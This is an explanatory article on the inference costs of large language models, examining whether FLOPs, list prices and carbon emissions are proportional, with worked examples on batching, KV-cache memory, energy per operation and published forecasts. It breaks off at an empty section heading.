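# The cost of running large language models: do computation, price and carbon emissions move together?

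## What is being counted, and what would "moving together" mean?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. After training a model, companies run it, often many millions of times, to answer requests from people and other programs. Engineers call this inference, or serving. Its cost has at least three measures: the arithmetic the computers carry out, the money paid, and the greenhouse gases that power stations and factories emit.

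Emissions are harder to find out than computation or price. Anyone who knows a model's design can estimate its computation on paper, and providers publish their prices online. Analysts therefore often estimate emissions from computation or price, which works only if the quantities move together in a suitable sense.

### How a model answers a request

Software first splits a request into tokens, the units that the model processes and that providers bill for. Anthropic's *Pricing* page for its Claude models estimates that one token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until a special token marks the end of the answer.

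The simplest way to generate text would be to process the entire text again for every new token. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, the work of attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, would then grow with the cube of the text's length. Servers therefore keep the intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory, in what is called the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two sets of numbers it holds). With the cache, attention work grows only with the square of the length, but the cache can take up a lot of memory. For LLaMA 2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), the cache for a single text of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7 gigabytes, so the caches for four such texts take up more memory than the model's own 26 gigabytes.

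Serving has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel, fill the cache and produce the first output token. In decode, they produce the remaining tokens one at a time, and each step reads the model's parameters and the cache from memory again. Prefill tends to keep the chips' arithmetic units busy, whereas decode tends to leave them waiting for memory. When a conversation continues, the server can reuse the cache from earlier turns and process only the new text. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls this step "append prefill".

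Decoding for one user leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so providers use batching, which means serving many requests at once on the same chips. In a worked example, How To Scale Your Model calculates the minimum time for one decode step of a 30-billion-parameter model on sixteen of Google's AI chips. The minimum is 2.5 milliseconds with 4 requests in the batch and about 21 milliseconds with 256. Each user waits about eight times longer for a token, but the chips produce about eight times as many tokens per second.

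Requests differ in length, so a server would waste capacity if each batch had to wait for its longest request. Continuous batching, which *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) describes, avoids this by letting finished requests leave and new ones join while the batch runs. Providers still have to balance speed against cost. They track the time to the first token, which depends mainly on prefill, and the time per output token, which increases as the batch grows. Traffic also varies, so utilisation, the share of a server's capacity in use over a period, rarely reaches 100%.

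### The quantities and their units

**Computation.** A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a computer's format for decimals. FLOPs is the number of these operations, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats inference as the production of tokens from energy, uses a rough count of two operations per parameter per token. That gives about 2 billion FLOPs per token for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 800 billion for one with 405 billion. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

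FLOPs have no formal, universal definition, as *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) points out, and some researchers count a multiplication with its following addition as a single operation, which halves the total. FLOPs are convenient because researchers can calculate them without running anything on a machine, but for the same reason they contain no information about the machine.

**Energy.** The basic unit is the joule. A device that draws one watt uses one joule per second, so a watt-hour is 3,600 joules and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million. Dividing joules per token by 3.6 therefore gives kilowatt-hours per million tokens, a conversion that the benchmark *Token Arena* (2026) applies. One joule per token is about 0.28 kilowatt-hours per million tokens.

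The energy figure depends heavily on which equipment is counted. Accelerator energy is the electricity used by the AI chips alone. Facility energy is all the electricity the service needs. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into the active AI chips, the host computers' processors and memory, idle machines kept ready for traffic spikes and failures, and overhead such as cooling and power conversion. Overhead is measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour used for computing requires another 0.2 for overhead.

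Analysts count **emissions** in grams of CO2-equivalent, a unit that puts other greenhouse gases on the same scale as carbon dioxide. The carbon intensity of electricity is the emissions per kilowatt-hour. It can be location-based, reflecting the mix of power stations on the local grid, or market-based, crediting the buyer for its clean-power contracts. Elsworth and colleagues use market-based figures for Google. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, an industry standard, excludes market-based figures.

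Making the hardware also causes emissions, and these embodied emissions have to be spread over the equipment's working life. In the specification's example, making a device emits 1,000 kilograms and the device lasts four years, so a user who reserves it for one hour accounts for around 28 grams. Any such figure also needs a denominator. For language models, the Foundation's extension of the standard, announced in *SCI for AI Specification Ratified*, includes the token as an option.

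**Money.** Serving cost is what the provider spends to produce tokens, including chips, buildings and electricity. List price is what the provider charges, usually at several rates, in dollars per million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for input read from the server's cache. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 3.6 cents, or about 2.4 cents if 1,500 of the input tokens come from the cache. List prices are public, but serving costs mostly have to be estimated.

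### Two chains of conversion

With these terms, the path from arithmetic to emissions becomes one line:

Emissions = FLOPs × joules per FLOP × facility overhead × carbon intensity + embodied emissions

FLOPs multiplied by joules per FLOP gives accelerator energy. Multiplying that by facility overhead, the ratio of facility energy to accelerator energy, gives facility energy. This overhead covers host computers and idle machines as well as PUE. Dividing the result by 3.6 million converts joules to kilowatt-hours, which can then be multiplied by a carbon intensity in grams per kilowatt-hour.

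An analyst who can measure accelerator power can estimate emissions from energy without counting FLOPs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) multiplies measured chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, by a PUE of 1.2 and by a carbon intensity of 332 grams per kilowatt-hour. It then adds 13 grams of embodied emissions per chip-hour, a figure it calls a rough approximation because manufacturers do not disclose the data. On those assumptions, a chip that draws 500 watts for an hour accounts for 1.04 kilowatt-hours at the facility and about 347 grams of emissions from electricity, or 360 with embodied emissions.

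The path to price is shorter:

Price = serving cost × (1 + markup)

Markup is expressed as a fraction of the provider's cost, so a markup of 0.5 means charging 50% more than it spends, and a negative markup means selling below cost. The price and emissions calculations share some inputs. Facility energy affects emissions through carbon intensity and serving cost through the electricity bill, and buying a chip adds to both cost and embodied emissions. But the price formula does not include carbon intensity, and the emissions formula does not include markup. *Position* therefore uses the spread of list prices only as motivation and does not infer a provider's marginal costs from it.

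Take two workloads, A and B, and leave embodied emissions aside at first. A's emissions divided by B's equal the ratio of their FLOPs, times the ratio of their joules per FLOP, times the ratio of their overheads, times the ratio of their carbon intensities. Emissions are therefore proportional to FLOPs only if the other three ratios are all one or happen to cancel. Embodied emissions must also grow in proportion to FLOPs, since a fixed addition would break the proportionality. For price to be proportional to FLOPs, the cost per FLOP and the markup must both stay constant.

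*RequestRouter* (2026), a paper on a method for saving energy, follows this rule. It equates the ratio of two runs' energy use with the ratio of their operational emissions only when the runs have the same location, time and PUE.

Location is the simplest factor to change. Under the default setting in Anthropic's *Data residency* documentation, a request to a Claude model may run in any available geography at one standard price. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also adds no surcharge when it sends a model request to another region. Suppose a request needs one watt-hour of facility energy and could run on identical machines in Stockholm or Mumbai. According to Google Cloud, the grid's carbon intensity in 2025 was 19 grams per kilowatt-hour in Stockholm and 598 in Mumbai. The FLOPs and the price are the same in both places, but electricity for the request emits 0.019 grams in Stockholm and 0.598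 in Mumbai, about 31 times as much, because the grids draw on different power stations. Price can also vary by location. Anthropic charges 1.1 times the standard rate to guarantee that a request stays in the United States, but that surcharge doesn't depend on the local grid's carbon intensity.

### How strong a claim, and about what?

"Computation, price and emissions move together" can be a strict claim or a very loose one. The table gives one set of invented FLOPs figures for four workloads, and three sets of invented emissions figures, each satisfying a different version of the claim.

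| Workload | FLOPs | Emissions: constant ratio | Emissions: same ranking | Emissions: loose correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| D | 8 | 24 | 30 | 10 |

An analyst can convert one measure into another only if the ratio between them is constant. If every unit of FLOPs brings three units of emissions, an analyst who knows the FLOPs of another workload can calculate its emissions. Converting a bill in dollars into tonnes of CO2 likewise requires a constant ratio between price and emissions.

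If FLOPs and emissions rank workloads in the same order, a workload with more FLOPs always emits more, but the amount can't be predicted from FLOPs alone. A buyer who only wants the lower-emitting of two options can choose the one with fewer FLOPs. But applying workload C's emissions per FLOP to workload D would give an estimate of 10 when the true figure is 30.

Under a loose correlation, heavy workloads still tend to emit more than light ones, but some pairs come out in the wrong order, here A with B and C with D. Such a correlation can support a rough statement about a large and varied group, but it is a poor guide to choosing between two similar models, even when the correlation coefficient is high. Across models that range from 1 billion to 400 billion parameters, differences in size alone can produce a high coefficient while models of similar size remain out of order. *The Efficiency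 Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) criticised a related habit in machine learning, where researchers assume that the various indicators of a model's cost correlate and so report only a few of them.

The claim also needs a subject, because different comparisons let different factors vary.

Requests sent to the same model at the same provider in the same hour share a grid, a building and a price list. But joules per FLOP can still differ between a short question and a long document, because the two have different balances of prefill and decode and may run in fuller or emptier batches. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) treats energy per token as depending on the model, the hardware, the serving system and the workload together.

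Comparing different models adds differences in size, design and answer length, and perhaps in the chips they run on. The provider can also set a separate markup for each model.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run, allow the clearest comparison between providers or places. Several companies can serve the same model, so FLOPs per token barely change between them, while hardware, utilisation, PUE, carbon intensity and markup may all differ.

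Any term in either formula can change from year to year. Providers replace chips, rewrite their serving software, sign new power contracts and cut prices to meet competition, and grids gain and lose power stations. An analyst who uses a ratio measured in one year to forecast several years ahead assumes that none of these changes will affect it.

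## Why do analyses of growing deployments treat the three as proportional?

Most published analyses assume, rather than argue, that computation, price and emissions are proportional. They use a formula, often in an appendix, that multiplies something easy to count by a fixed factor. This holds constant everything that could differ between workloads or years.

### Counting operations and tokens

Agents are programs that call a language model repeatedly to work through a task, so one job can take dozens of calls. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (Lalan, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that write tests for software. Its appendix on computation cost counts the usual two operations per parameter for every token, in both prompt and output. One round on the harder of its two sets of programs comes to 3,584 trillion FLOPs, equivalent to running 25,600 tokens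 through a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper presents the count as a "hardware-agnostic measure of computational demand" and does not convert it to energy or money. The count is also rough, because it includes the same source code in full on every round, although a server could reuse the KV cache for that code.

*Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki, 2026) estimates the carbon emissions of three commercial models given real bug reports to fix. It multiplies the number of output tokens by a fixed electricity use per token and by the grid's carbon intensity, then adds a second fixed amount per token. It sets the electricity use at 0.48 milliwatt-hours per token for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and 6.68 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

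Both terms scale with output, so the estimate leaves out the carbon from reading prompts. Yet prompts made up more than 99% of the tokens in these runs, because an agent resends its growing history at every step. Ruf and colleagues acknowledge this and call their totals lower bounds. They also point out that reading a token takes far less energy than writing one, so prompts may account for most of the tokens without causing most of the carbon emissions. The omission could still distort the comparison between models. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 54 steps per task and Opus 24, and the estimate ignores the reading required by the extra steps.

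Inference.net's online *LLM Token Production Energy Cost Calculator* relies on a single efficiency constant. Its default example is a model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token and processes a million tokens, which takes 64 quadrillion FLOPs at two per parameter per token. The calculator assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip performs 659 billion FLOPs per joule and doubles that figure for 16-bit numbers, which gives about 48,600 joules, or 0.0135 kilowatt-hours. A PUE of 1.2 raises this to 0.0162 kilowatt-hours, which produces 3.9 grams of CO2 on a grid that emits 243 grams per kilowatt-hour. The "total cost" of a quarter of a cent covers only electricity. Inference.net notes that the formula leaves out memory bandwidth.

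*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses a similar estimator based only on parameter counts, so two models of equal size always get the same energy per token. For a model with 120 billion parameters, it gives 0.37 joules per output token and 0.45 per input token. Ruf and colleagues leave out input tokens, although by this estimate each one uses more energy than an output token.

### Forecasts

Forecasters apply the same step to much larger totals. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI computing to a model of the US economy and its energy system. They calculate electricity demand as FLOPs times joules per FLOP, and their baseline holds joules per FLOP fixed until 2050. In that baseline, AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, roughly a tenth of US electricity. Kim and colleagues had to double the coefficient they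 took from the literature to match observed statistics.

They use the fixed ratio as a reference case and also run scenarios in which chips improve. In the scenario with faster improvement, demand falls to levels they consider implausibly low. They conclude that electricity demand does not grow linearly with AI services.

In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) work backwards from electricity to tokens. They divide a projected 326 terawatt-hours of US AI electricity in 2028 by 0.0005 watt-hours per token and get 225,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth. The measurements they cite range from 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token, so the same division could give from about 56,000 to 1.1 million tokens a day.

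*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) estimates the energy used by a billion queries a day by scaling up the energy per query. In its scenario, a tenth of queries use test-time scaling, in which a model writes thousands of intermediate tokens before it answers, and these queries account for about half of all tokens. With expected efficiency improvements, the total is 0.8 gigawatt-hours a day. The forecast of those improvements rests partly on the claim that "cost per token is the dominant driver of AI adoption", which assumes that pressure to cut cost will also reduce energy use.

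### Starting from price

Work on model routing, which sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, usually measures cost in dollars. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses a hypothetical price list on which the expensive model costs 25 times as much per token. If only 2% of requests go to it, the bill falls by a factor of 16.9, but if those requests each use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, it falls by a factor of only 1.46. Elbakoury and colleagues claim to save money, not energy. Treating 16.9 as an energy saving assumes that energy per token also differs by a factor of 25, but they say that providers set rates by a model's capability as well as its serving cost.

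Other papers link the measures explicitly. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) gives a single ratio for three measures, describing a model with 7 billion parameters as "10–30× cheaper (in latency, energy consumption, and FLOPs)" than one with 70 to 175 billion. The parameter counts differ by a factor of 10 to 25, so the range is close to what FLOPs per token alone would give. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), which tests models on environmental law enforcement, adjusts scores for resource use. It uses parameter counts for open-weight models and list prices "as a proxy for the resource consumption of closed-source models", so a price cut would make a closed model appear to consume less.

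A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, estimates electricity use from price. It takes a price of about $1.40 per million tokens, assumes that providers spend 60% of it on delivering the service and 12% of that on electricity, and divides by 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to get about 1.7 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. After publication, the author cut the assumed price from about $5 to about $1, following new evidence on what agent users pay. With the other values unchanged, this lowers the electricity estimate from 6 kilowatt-hours to 1.2, without any new information about the machines. The author concedes that prices "may not reliably reveal underlying compute or electricity costs".

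Converted to the same unit, the factors in these analyses are far apart.

| Analysis | Tokens covered | Assumed kWh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Token Production Energy Cost Calculator* | Any, 32 billion active parameters | 0.016 |
| *From Tokens to Watt-hours* | Output, 120 billion parameters | 0.10 |
| Ruf and colleagues | Output, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.48 |
| Litowitz and colleagues | Output, mid-range estimate | 0.50 |
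| *ai energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* | All tokens in agent work | 1.7 |
| Ruf and colleagues | Output, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.7 |

The highest estimate is about 400 times the lowest. Differences in model size, in the mix of input and output, and in the equipment counted explain part of the gap, but the constants for energy per FLOP also differ. Kim and colleagues' baseline works out at 77 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP, including data-centre overheads, while the Inference.net calculator's works out at 0.9. Kim and colleagues fitted their constant to national electricity statistics, whereas Inference.net based its constant on a chip's specifications.

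### How FLOPs became the standard measure

The habit of treating the three as proportional is older than mass use of language models. In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) wanted researchers to report efficiency alongside accuracy, using a measure that would stay the same across laboratories, years and machines. They rejected carbon because it depends on the local electricity supply, electricity because it depends on the hardware, running time because it depends on both the hardware and what else the machine is doing, and model size because models of equal size can do different amounts of work. They chose floating-point operations, which they described as "tied to the amount of energy consumed", but warned that the count ignores memory use, which can add to both energy use and monetary cost. The count is better suited to comparing two model designs than to estimating emissions.

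*LLMCarbon* (Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues, 2023) calculates carbon emissions from the FLOP count. It divides the FLOPs by the chips' actual speed (their peak speed times an efficiency factor) to get the running time, multiplies that by power, PUE and carbon intensity, and adds embodied emissions. The results came within 8.2% of footprints Google had published.

The power step also multiplies by efficiency, so efficiency cancels out if both steps use the same value. A chip running at 20% of its peak speed takes five times as long, but in the formula it draws a fifth of its peak power, so the calculated energy is the same. Each type of chip is then treated as having a fixed energy use per FLOP, however busy the operator keeps it.

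### The case for a fixed factor

The three quantities share a cause, which is time on accelerators. Suppose a server draws one kilowatt and costs $4 an hour. A request that occupies it for nine seconds uses 2.5 watt-hours and costs one cent, and a request that takes twice as long uses twice the energy and costs twice as much. *LLM Router* (2026) estimates the cost of locally run models this way, from response time and the rental price of a chip. For one model on one type of server under a steady load, a fixed factor for converting between the quantities can work well.

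The link weakens when the load changes. Providers charge by the token, but "GPU energy is consumed over inference windows" (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*). A provider can fit many requests or few into the same window.

Analysts of closed models often rely on tokens and prices because they have no better data, and many could make no estimate without them. Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, describe such models as a black box because outsiders know only what the provider chooses to disclose. Google has reported 0.24 watt-hours for a median text prompt to its Gemini models, and OpenAI's chief executive has given 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, note that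 such disclosures differ in the statistic they use and the equipment they include. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of energy figures for AI tasks, attributes most of the disagreement among published figures to causes other than physics.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for corporate emissions, also lets a company roughly estimate the emissions from a service by multiplying its spending on that service by an average emissions factor for the sector.

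Another defence of treating the three as proportional is that use is growing rapidly. *Position* puts daily token use in China at about 140 trillion by March 2026, roughly 1,000 times the level of early 2024. If energy per token halved over that period, a fixed energy factor per token would show energy use growing 1,000-fold when it had grown 500-fold. Either figure is large enough to show that the growth matters. Garland and Heneghan also defend order-of-magnitude estimates for budgets and scenarios when providers publish nothing better.

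Power grid planners have less room for error. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, reports that the research institute EPRI expects US data centres to use between 383 and 793 terawatt-hours in 2030, so a twofold error would be about as large as the whole range. He criticises analysts who take the energy of one query, "multiply by user growth, and call it a forecast". He instead trusts projections that start from equipment shipments or construction projects, although those are proxies too.

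### Cheaper need not mean greener

Vanderbauwhede objected in early 2025 that falling prices do not show that emissions are falling. He estimated that a 60-megawatt data centre with 10,000 servers costs about $120 million a year for the servers, $30 million for the building and its infrastructure, and $15 million for electricity. Electricity is 9% of that total. His server figure covers buying each machine only once in twenty years, but he says he assumes they are replaced every five, which would make electricity's share even smaller. A provider therefore gains more by keeping its servers busy than by saving power, and he attributed most of the fall in prices to competition. Litowitz and colleagues cite a thousandfold fall in the price of a fixed level of performance between 2021 and late 2024, and list competition as one cause that lowers prices without saving energy.

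Vanderbauwhede's evidence is weaker on energy than on costs. He started from 3 watt-hours per query for GPT-3, about ten times the figures that Google and OpenAI have since given for their newer models. The lower figures support his point that electricity is a small part of the price, but cast doubt on his claim that none of the models had become dramatically more efficient.

If an estimate is always wrong by the same factor, the error cancels out of a forecast of growth. Garland and Heneghan found that the usual shortcut for estimating electricity use, multiplying one typical energy figure by the number of prompts, has an error that grows. In their model of a typical Australian university with 20,000 students, the shortcut understates electricity use by a factor of about 3.4 in 2026 and about 15 in a high-use scenario for 2030, because a few heavy requests use most of the energy and agents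 turn one prompt into many calls. The university's demand grows about 17-fold in the full model, from 17.3 to 287.4 megawatt-hours a year, but the shortcut would show less than fourfold growth.

Errors can also multiply along the chain from FLOPs to emissions. If joules per FLOP, facility overhead and carbon intensity are each too low by a factor of two, the result is too low by a factor of eight. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they partly cancel, and the typical error is closer to a factor of three. An analyst can correct a consistent bias with a better constant, as Kim and colleagues did when they doubled theirs, but no single constant can correct errors that change direction from one workload to the next. The test for each link is therefore how large its error is and whether the error has a consistent direction.

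## How well do FLOPs predict energy?

Joules per FLOP, the first factor in the chain from FLOPs to emissions, depends on how much data the chip moves for each operation. That amount varies with prompt length, batch size and model design.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a stack of layers, and most of the work in each layer is multiplication by large tables of parameters, called weights. For each token, the chip multiplies every weight by one number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOPs per weight.

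*SweetSpot* (Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) counts the FLOPs per token in a single layer. Let d be the hidden dimension, the number of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Attention multiplies by four d × d tables of weights, which takes 8d² FLOPs. The layer's other part, the feed-forward network, widens the token's representation to 4d numbers and narrows it again, which takes 16d². The layer therefore takes 24d² FLOPs and has 12d² weights. Adding up the layers gives the usual rule of two FLOPs per parameter per token.

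Attention also does some arithmetic that involves no weights. The chip compares a new token with the stored keys of all n earlier tokens, then uses the scores to combine their stored values. This takes 4nd FLOPs per layer, where d is the model's hidden dimension, so it matches the weight arithmetic when n reaches 6d. In a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, that happens at about 24,600 tokens. For a short chat, two FLOPs per parameter is therefore close to the full count, but agents now work with much longer texts. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) cites a median prompt of 68,000 tokens for agent work. At that length, the same model would do nearly three times as much of this attention arithmetic as weight arithmetic for each token.

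Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their feed-forward weights into groups and send each token through only a few of those groups. Alibaba's Qwen 3 30B A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for any one token, so it requires about 6 billion FLOPs per token instead of 60 billion.

Some estimators, such as the one in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, count six FLOPs per parameter per token, a figure that comes from work on training. This is three times too high for inference, because training also runs a backward pass to work out how to adjust each weight. The simplest version of that estimator doesn't count memory energy separately, so the overcount of arithmetic partly makes up for the missing energy.

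### Why energy per operation varies

A chip uses far more energy to fetch a number from memory than to do arithmetic with it. For Nvidia's H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* gives 0.52 picojoules per 16-bit operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit read from main memory. Reading one 16-bit weight takes about 187 picojoules, roughly 180 times as much as the two operations that use it. Energy per FLOP therefore depends on how many times the chip uses a weight per read.

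The gap in time is even wider. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second and 3.35 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth. At those speeds, reading a 16-bit weight from memory takes about 295 times as long as multiplying and adding with it.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 16 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits per weight. In this example, it runs on one H100 with a single user, who sends a prompt of 2,000 tokens. During prefill, the chip reads the weights once, in 4.8 milliseconds. Applying them to all 2,000 tokens takes 34 trillion FLOPs, or about 34 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the speed.

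In decode, the chip reads all 16 gigabytes again for every output token but does only about 17 billion FLOPs per token, which would take 0.017 milliseconds. For an answer of 500 tokens, the reads alone take at least 2.4 seconds. The prompt takes four times as much arithmetic as the answer but about a seventieth of the time. With the energy figures above, the prompt uses about 19 joules and the answer about 770, so a FLOP in the answer uses roughly 160 times as much energy as one in the prompt.

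Batching reduces the time spent reading weights per request, because the chip can use each weight for every request in the batch before reading the next one. If 64 requests run together, each accounts for a sixty-fourth of that time. Batching doesn't reduce the time spent reading the KV cache per request, because each request has its own cache and the chip has to read all of it for every new token.

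Llama 3.1 8B has a fairly small cache because it uses grouped-query attention. Attention runs many comparisons in parallel, called heads, and in this model every four heads share one set of keys and values. The cache still takes up 131 kilobytes per token of text, or 262 megabytes for 2,000 tokens. The table shows the minimum chip time per output token when every request in the batch has 2,000 tokens of context.

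| Requests in the batch | Reading weights (microseconds) | Reading the KV cache (microseconds) | Arithmetic (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,780 | 78 | 17 |
| 16 | 299 | 78 | 17 |
| 64 | 75 | 78 | 17 |
| 240 | 20 | 78 | 17 |

Increasing the batch from 1 request to 64 cuts the total reading time per token by a factor of 32. Going from 64 to 240 cuts it only by a further factor of 1.6, because by then most of the reading is from the cache. The batch can't grow much beyond 240, because the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the weights leave room for about 240 caches of this size.

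Longer texts make both problems worse. With 8,000 tokens of context per request, only about 60 requests fit, and each output token needs about 390 microseconds of reading, four times as much as in the last row of the table. The FLOP count per token rises by only 18%.

These figures rest on several simplifications. Real programs don't reach rated speeds, and the example ignores scheduling, communication between chips and the memory the serving software itself needs. Chips read and calculate at the same time, so a step takes about as long as the slower of the two, not their sum. A chip waiting for memory draws less than its full power, so a 295-fold gap in time does not become a 295-fold gap in energy.

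A chip still draws some power while it waits, though. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish static power, which a chip draws whatever it is doing, from dynamic power, which rises with activity. The longer a job leaves the arithmetic units waiting, the more static energy it uses for the same work. The team measured the electricity used by Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 chips across 46 models and 1,858 configurations, and found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. This saving is much smaller than the reading times in the table would suggest, partly because power draw also rose with batch size.

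Chung and colleagues also found that larger caches reduce the number of requests a GPU can run at once. They tested Qwen 3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters and can answer directly or write out long chains of reasoning first. In ordinary conversation it wrote 627 tokens on average, and a B200 could run 512 requests at once. On graduate-level science questions it wrote 7,035 tokens on average, and the larger caches left room for only 128 requests. Energy per output token was 0.151 joules in conversation and 0.312 on the science questions. At two FLOPs per parameter, the weight arithmetic takes 64 billion operations per token in both cases, so energy per FLOP roughly doubled. The conversations used 0.209 joules per token when they were also run at a batch size of 128, so the smaller batch explains only part of the difference.

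### FLOP estimates against measured energy

Some researchers nonetheless recommend a single conversion factor. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), which proposes a reporting method for AI in education, assumes about 2 trillion FLOPs per joule on an H100 in a data centre with a PUE of 1.5. That is more than the chip's rating for dense 16-bit arithmetic, which works out to about 1.4 trillion operations per joule at its full power of 700 watts, before any overhead for cooling.

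*The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) estimates energy per FLOP by dividing a chip's rated power by its peak speed and by a utilisation efficiency, which accounts for idle arithmetic units and is typically 30% to 60% for inference. For an H100, this gives 1.2 to 2.4 picojoules per FLOP, so the choice of efficiency alone can double the estimate.

Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, tested how far energy estimates based on FLOPs fall short. They took the lengths of real requests from three public logs, sorted the requests by length and processed them on an Nvidia RTX A6000 workstation chip in the largest batches that fitted in memory. They ran the requests with PyTorch, a general-purpose machine-learning library, and with vLLM, which is designed for serving language models. For comparison,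 they counted the FLOPs and calculated the energy the chip would use if it worked at its rated speed and power throughout.

| Request log | Mean input tokens | Mean output tokens | Measured energy ÷ FLOP estimate, PyTorch | Measured energy ÷ FLOP estimate, vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BurstGPT (short chats) | 257 | 35 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Azure conversation | 1,632 | 106 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Azure code | 2,511 | 23 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

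The estimate was too low in all six cases, by between 27% and a factor of six. It was closest for the code requests, which have about a hundred input tokens for every output token and so consist mostly of prefill. Energy use also depended on the software. On BurstGPT, vLLM used 73% less energy than PyTorch with the same model and requests.

For a provider that keeps one software stack and fills its batches, FLOPs underestimate energy by a fairly steady factor. With vLLM, multiplying the FLOP estimate by about 1.44 would bring it within 14% of the measured energy for all three logs. But Fernandez and colleagues simulated offline processing, in which requests can wait until a batch is full, whereas a live service has to answer at once and often runs smaller batches. The study also left out inputs of more than about 8,000 tokens and outputs of more than 512.

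*SweetSpot* seems at first to give a much better result for FLOPs. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues ran 13 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on H100s under heavy load, with inputs and outputs of 64 to 4,096 tokens, and fitted formulas for energy per output token to the results. Assuming a constant energy per token gave an average error of 130%. A formula with the same terms as the FLOP count reduced the error to 2.27%, and adding the memory operations reduced it to 1.79%.

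The fit supports the formula's description of how energy depends on input and output length for a model that has already been measured, but it doesn't show that energy is proportional to FLOPs. The researchers fitted the formula to each model separately and let every term have its own coefficient, so the weight arithmetic for an output token could use far more energy than the same arithmetic for an input token. If energy were proportional to FLOPs, the two would be equal. Memory operations also grow with the same combinations of input and output length as the FLOPs, apart from one fixed amount per request, so the coefficients in a formula with only FLOP terms can include most of the energy spent on memory.

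Comparing models on FLOPs requires one set of coefficients for all of them. The SIMPLE law, which covers the same models on the same type of chip, has four coefficients in total. Its average error is 12%. For the whole request it reads:

Energy = a × d²L × input + b × dLR × (input × output + output²/2) + (c + e × dL) × output

Here L is the number of layers, "input" and "output" are numbers of tokens, and a, b, c and e are the fitted coefficients. R is the number of key and value sets divided by the number of query heads, so it is 1 in standard attention and 1/4 in Llama 3.1 8B.

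The first term covers prefill and grows with d²L, as the weight arithmetic does, so FLOPs are a good guide to energy in that phase. The second term covers reading the cache, and the third covers the rest of the work for each output token. The third term grows with dL, although the FLOP count grows with d²L. Doubling a model's width therefore quadruples the weight arithmetic per output token, but under the law, this part of the energy at most doubles. The largest model in the data had 9 billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold for models many times that size.

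With grouped-query attention, a small change in FLOPs can accompany a large change in energy use. Sharing each set of keys and values among four heads reduces the FLOPs for weight multiplications by only an eighth, from 24d² to 21d² per token per layer, but it cuts the key-value cache to a quarter of its size. *SweetSpot* reports an average of 20.7 tokens per joule for OPT 1.3B, an older model without grouped-query attention, and 49.1 for Qwen 2 1.5B, which has slightly more parameters but shares each set among six heads.

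Reusing a cache also cuts FLOPs more than it cuts energy. By the SIMPLE law, a typical agent request uses 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one, mostly because its prompt is so long. If the server holds the cache for the earlier text, prefill energy falls by 93%, but the request still uses 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one because the chip has to read the long cache for every token it generates.

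### Small models and single layers

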